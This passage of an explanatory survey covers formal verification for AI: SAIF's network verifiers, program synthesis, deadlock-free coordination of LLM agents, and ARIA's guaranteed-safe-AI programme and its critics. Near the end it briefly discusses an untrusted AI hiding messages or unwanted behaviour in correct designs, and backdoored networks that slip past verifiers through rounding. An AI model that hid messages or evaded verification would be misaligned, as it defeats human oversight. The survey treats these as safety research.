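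| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Images A and B have the same top prototype, the royal beak, with the same value of 8. Image A is classified as royal, scoring 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, while image B is classified as emperor, scoring 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that gives only the top prototype would be the same for both images, so it wouldn't show why the decisions differ.

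An abductive latent explanation adds prototypes until the decision is certain. For image A, two are enough. If the royal beak has the value 8, the emperor neck patch has the value 3 and every other value lies between 0 and 3, then royal scores at least 14 points more than emperor. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because it has the second-highest value, so none of the remaining values can exceed 3.

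Soria and colleagues also use distances. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch is between 4 and 6 away from the second. Rules like this give guaranteed bounds through simple arithmetic, without a verifier, so the method works on larger photographs than pixel-based methods can usually handle.

But the explanations are often long. The researchers added prototypes from the highest value down and needed on average 9 for MNIST, 41 for CIFAR-10, 239 for a collection of bird species and almost 900 for CIFAR-100. The ten prototypes with the highest values were usually not enough, which undermines the common claim that these networks are interpretable by design. Using distances shortened the CIFAR-10 explanations to about nine patch–prototype pairs, but the bird explanations averaged over 10,000. Explanations were much longer for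 wrong decisions than for correct ones, so a long explanation might be a sign of an error.

Explaining by learned parts also makes the guarantee less meaningful. It covers every image whose patches have the stated similarities, but nobody can tell by looking at a photograph whether it meets that condition, and the explanation doesn't show which pixel changes would break it. Soria and colleagues added names like "royal beak" for the reader, as the learned prototypes have none.

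Many newer prototype networks compare the directions of the number lists instead of the distances between them, but the usual measure of difference in direction does not satisfy the distance rule above. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) replaces that measure with the angle between the lists, which does satisfy the rule. It also extends the method to prototypes that are probability distributions, so that people can compare the explanations of networks with quite different designs.

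### Searching for programs

Another option is program synthesis, which constructs an ordinary program instead of a network. The specification is often just a few examples. Given "Ada Lovelace → A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing → A. Turing", the computer might find a program that joins the first letter, a full stop, a space and the last word.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so the order in which a search tries them matters a great deal. A statistical model or neural network can score how promising each program is, and a best-first search then tries the most promising ones first. Earlier searches of this kind slowed down as they ran, because the time needed to produce the next program grew with the number already produced.

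Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde removed this slowdown in *EcoSearch* (2024). Their algorithm builds larger programs from smaller ones, and they proved that it has constant delay, meaning that the time between one program and the next doesn't grow as the search goes on. The proof applies to cost functions that the search can evaluate before it builds a program. On two standard sets of tasks, DeepCoder and FlashFill, EcoSearch solved 12% to 70% more tasks than its predecessors and reached their totals 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast. But constant delay doesn't shrink the space of programs, and a program that fits all the examples may still not be the one the user wanted.

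The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where the result of training is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The policy is usually a network, but in programmatic reinforcement learning it is a program. Consider a simple one for a car:

if gap < 2 × speed, brake; otherwise, keep the current speed.

Suppose the car must always brake when the gap is below 20 and the speed is above 10. Under those conditions, 2 × speed is more than 20, so the gap is smaller than 2 × speed and the program brakes. The proof takes one line because the program has only two cases, separated by a condition an engineer can read. For a network with the same behaviour, a verifier might have to split the problem into far more cases, which may not mean anything to a reader.

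However, programs with loops can be as hard to verify as any other software, and a short program is unlikely to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. Proving that the car never crashes would also require a model of the car and the road. No title on SAIF's publication list is about policies of this kind, and the EcoSearch experiments did not involve control.

### Coordinating language-model agents

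In systems built from several large language models, ordinary code passes messages between models whose answers nobody can predict. Such a system can fail even if every model answers well. For example, if a writing agent waits for comments before it sends a draft, and a reviewing agent waits for the draft before it sends comments, neither will ever act. Testing can easily miss this kind of deadlock when it occurs only after an unusual sequence of messages.

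Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a language that prevents such errors by construction. It is modelled on message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The developer describes the whole exchange, for example that the writer sends a draft to the reviewer, who then sends comments back. A translation procedure derives a separate program for each agent, so the writer's program sends the draft and then waits for comments, while the reviewer's waits for the draft and then sends comments. Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs cannot deadlock. ZipperGen is an open-source Python version.

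The proof works because the language keeps the exchange of messages separate from calls to models, calls to software tools and decisions by people. It treats the results of these calls and decisions as unpredictable, so the guarantee holds whatever a model answers but cannot show that the answer is true. In one example, a protocol requires agents to agree on a medical diagnosis. The method can establish that the messages flow as specified, but the agents may still agree on the wrong disease. In an extension, a language model writes the coordination plan while the system is running. The same structural guarantees apply to that plan, whether or not it is a good way to do the job.

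## How SAIF compares with proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Bollig's coordination language guarantees some properties of a system without proving anything about the language models inside it. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI have a similar aim, but for much more powerful AI and its effects in the physical world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee derived from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

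### How the three components fit together

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. Each minute the network reads the level h and chooses how far to raise it, N(h), which is between 0 and 1.5 metres. In the same minute, customers draw off d metres. The world model is

next level = h + N(h) − d, with 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 1,

and the safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10. Nobody has to predict demand exactly, because the model allows any value in the range.

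Now suppose a verifier proves that N(h) ≤ 0.5 whenever h is between 9 and 10. When the level is in that range, it can't rise, since at least 0.5 metres leaves every minute. If the level is below 9 metres, it is still below 9 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 10 a minute later. A tank that starts at 10 metres or less therefore never overflows.

A tool like PyRAT can prove the statement about N(h), which concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. The conclusion about the tank also depends on the world model. If debris blocks the outlet, d falls to 0 and the tank can overflow from 9.8 metres, although the proof about the network is still correct.

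Engineers often express the second half of this argument as a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. No step allowed by the model can take B from 0 or below to a positive value. For the tank, B(h) = h − 10 works. Finding a barrier certificate for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier.

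### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its director, Nora Ammann, puts the programme's size at about £60 million in her profile for MATS, a research training programme. That is more than the roughly €43 million shared by all nine initial PEPR IA projects.

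The original plan, from early 2024, had three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in 2025. David Dalrymple, the founding paper's first author and the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the skills that ARIA had planned to pay specialists to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

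Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for changing course: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has two technical areas:

- Tooling covers a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, and databases that can demand a proof before they accept a change. It also includes ways for people to write and audit specifications, and research on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.
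- Applications puts these tools to use. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the internet.

ARIA's programme has a precedent in HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS's verified components, among them a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have always taken a lot of work, and ARIA is betting that AI will now do it.

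### Where SAIF overlaps and where it differs

In most of SAIF's work, the set X of permitted inputs is the only description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues count constraints on the inputs as a world model in one of their examples, but they point out that without a world model, a verifier can establish only properties of inputs and outputs. For the tank, the verifier could then prove the inequality for N(h) but nothing about whether the tank overflows.

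Some of SAIF's partners and guests have gone further. At SAIF's meeting in April 2026, Blaise Genest, who co-wrote the paper on exact treatment of a few neurons, spoke about obtaining safe controllers and verifying barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is meaningful only relative to a model of what the controller acts on, so this talk is the closest SAIF's meetings have come to the idea of a world model in the founding paper on guaranteed safe AI.

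SAIF and ARIA are more alike in how they treat uncertainty. ARIA wants models that can combine known probabilities with quantities whose probabilities are unknown. The p-boxes of Goubault and Putot do this for a network's inputs. At the same meeting, Francesc Pifarre Esquerda of LIX presented another approach, which uses copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

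Their specifications differ more. Those in CAISAR mostly relate the outputs of one or more networks to their inputs, while ARIA's are meant to describe what happens over time, for example by limiting how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

SAIF is strongest in verifiers. ARIA's thesis lists PyRAT's two main techniques, abstract interpretation and splitting into cases, among the ways to obtain evidence that a system meets its specification. However, the founding paper requires a proof that others can check. If a verifier writes out a proof certificate along with its verdict, users need to trust only a much smaller checking program instead of the large, heavily optimised verifier. Marabou can produce such certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), which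 compares tools, does not list CAISAR or α,β-CROWN as able to do so.

SAIF and these proposals differ most in what they verify. SAIF's partners mostly try to prove properties of networks that have already been trained. ARIA also wants AI systems to produce software, hardware designs and controllers with accompanying proofs. SAIF's closest work to this is on program synthesis.

### A contact between the two communities

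SAIF's statement of purpose mentions neither guaranteed safe AI nor ARIA, but researchers from the two communities do work together, for example on the paper by Cordeiro and colleagues. Two of its authors, Julien Girard-Satabin and Augustin Lemesle, work at CEA and helped to develop CAISAR and PyRAT. Another, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, had an ARIA grant for mathematics for safe AI. According to the acknowledgements, the CEA authors' work was funded by the French grant ANR-23-DEGR-0001, which is not SAIF's, so the paper is evidence only of a connection between individual researchers.

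Its subject is how to get from a proof about a network to a proof about the system that contains it. Cordeiro and colleagues divide this into three steps:

1. The network has some property, stated in the rescaled numbers it works with.
2. Any network with that property gives suitable answers in ordinary units, once the surrounding program has converted its inputs and outputs.
3. Any component that gives suitable answers makes the whole program meet its requirement.

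CAISAR and Vehicle, a language that Komendantskaya and Matthew Daggitt helped to develop, would complement each other well. CAISAR can send the first step to many different verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer, but it can pass the result to Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, where a user can prove the third step.

### Is the model of the world good enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that formal proofs are useful, but they doubt that anyone can prove what advanced AI will do in the real world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had proved that certain bugs could not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth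 of the risk.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Even people who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity make this objection. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* rejects waiting for a proof of safety, because the proof could rest on a mistake about how the world works.

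Ammann replied to such criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, like the range of demand in the tank example. A monitor can compare the model with new measurements while the system runs, and a simpler backup controller can take over if the two don't match. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe forever.

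In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This goes too far, because the tank's guarantee depends on an outflow of at least 0.5 metres per minute, which a flow meter can check. He is more persuasive when he complains that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to show that the method is feasible and the dangers of general AI to show that it is needed. Another commenter asked how anyone could model everything a manipulative AI might do to a human mind, a question the tank example does not help answer.

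SAIF avoids most of this objection by claiming less, since a proof that N(X) ⊆ Y is not a prediction about the world. But anyone who uses the network still has to assume that the real inputs will lie in X, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in practice. The common substitute is a small region around each training example.

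### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson's main example here is a machine that makes DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who advocate provably safe AI, proposed that such machines come with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting whether an unknown virus would harm people might require simulating the human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

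One commenter on Dickson's article replied that the proposals include narrower properties, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Ammann similarly wants to specify which situations a system must avoid in a particular setting, without trying to write down everything people value. This makes the task much easier, but the proof then doesn't cover dangers that nobody listed. Another commenter, replying to Omohundro in the discussion of Dickson's article, showed that this problem arises even for ordinary software. Even if programmers can prove that their program always behaves as intended, they can't easily prove that its harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server.

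This objection applies to SAIF in full, and it is a large part of why the project's partners so often settle for local robustness.

### Are the networks too large?

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for useful verification, and that proofs about exact numbers are irrelevant to networks that run on rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite evidence for this second point from researchers who found inputs that break a network's proven property once the computer rounds its calculations, and from others who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. PyRAT's careful rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result can also depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and the standard file format for networks does not specify that order.

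Most advocates of guaranteed safe AI respond by not verifying the large network. Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, which a small trusted program would check. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) calls a version of this "vericoding", in which a neural network writes a program and proves that it is correct. He reported success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% in three programming languages. These figures are a year old and probably understate what models can do now.

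An untrusted AI might still hide a message or unwanted behaviour in a correct design. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have a single correct solution, and a commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify. Ammann also suggests a weaker version that only limits the AI's choice of solutions.

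Hatfield-Dodds objects that verified programs won't match neural networks at the tasks for which people most need neural networks. SAIF's work is relevant to those tasks because its verifiers analyse the network itself, but this also means SAIF cannot avoid the problem of size as Omohundro and Tegmark do.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification. The prediction about proving now looks right. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that people had expected to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Such a proof must spell out every step, including the trivial ones that mathematicians skip when writing for each other.

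This makes ARIA's plan considerably more plausible, since the effort of writing proofs was the main reason so little software had them. But the theorem already had a perfect specification, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed on that statement for centuries. There is no comparable statement for "this picture shows a pedestrian". AI can help people write specifications, for instance by pointing out surprising consequences of a draft, but people still have to decide whether the result is what they want. Ammann expects this to become the critical task for people as AI takes over the proofs.

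The effect on SAIF's verifiers is less direct. They already analyse networks automatically, and when they fail, it is usually because there are too many cases or the approximations are too loose. More AI agents writing proofs as a mathematician would do not remove those cases, but they could find better approximations or certificates, or write better verifiers, as the rapid development of Vibecheck suggests.
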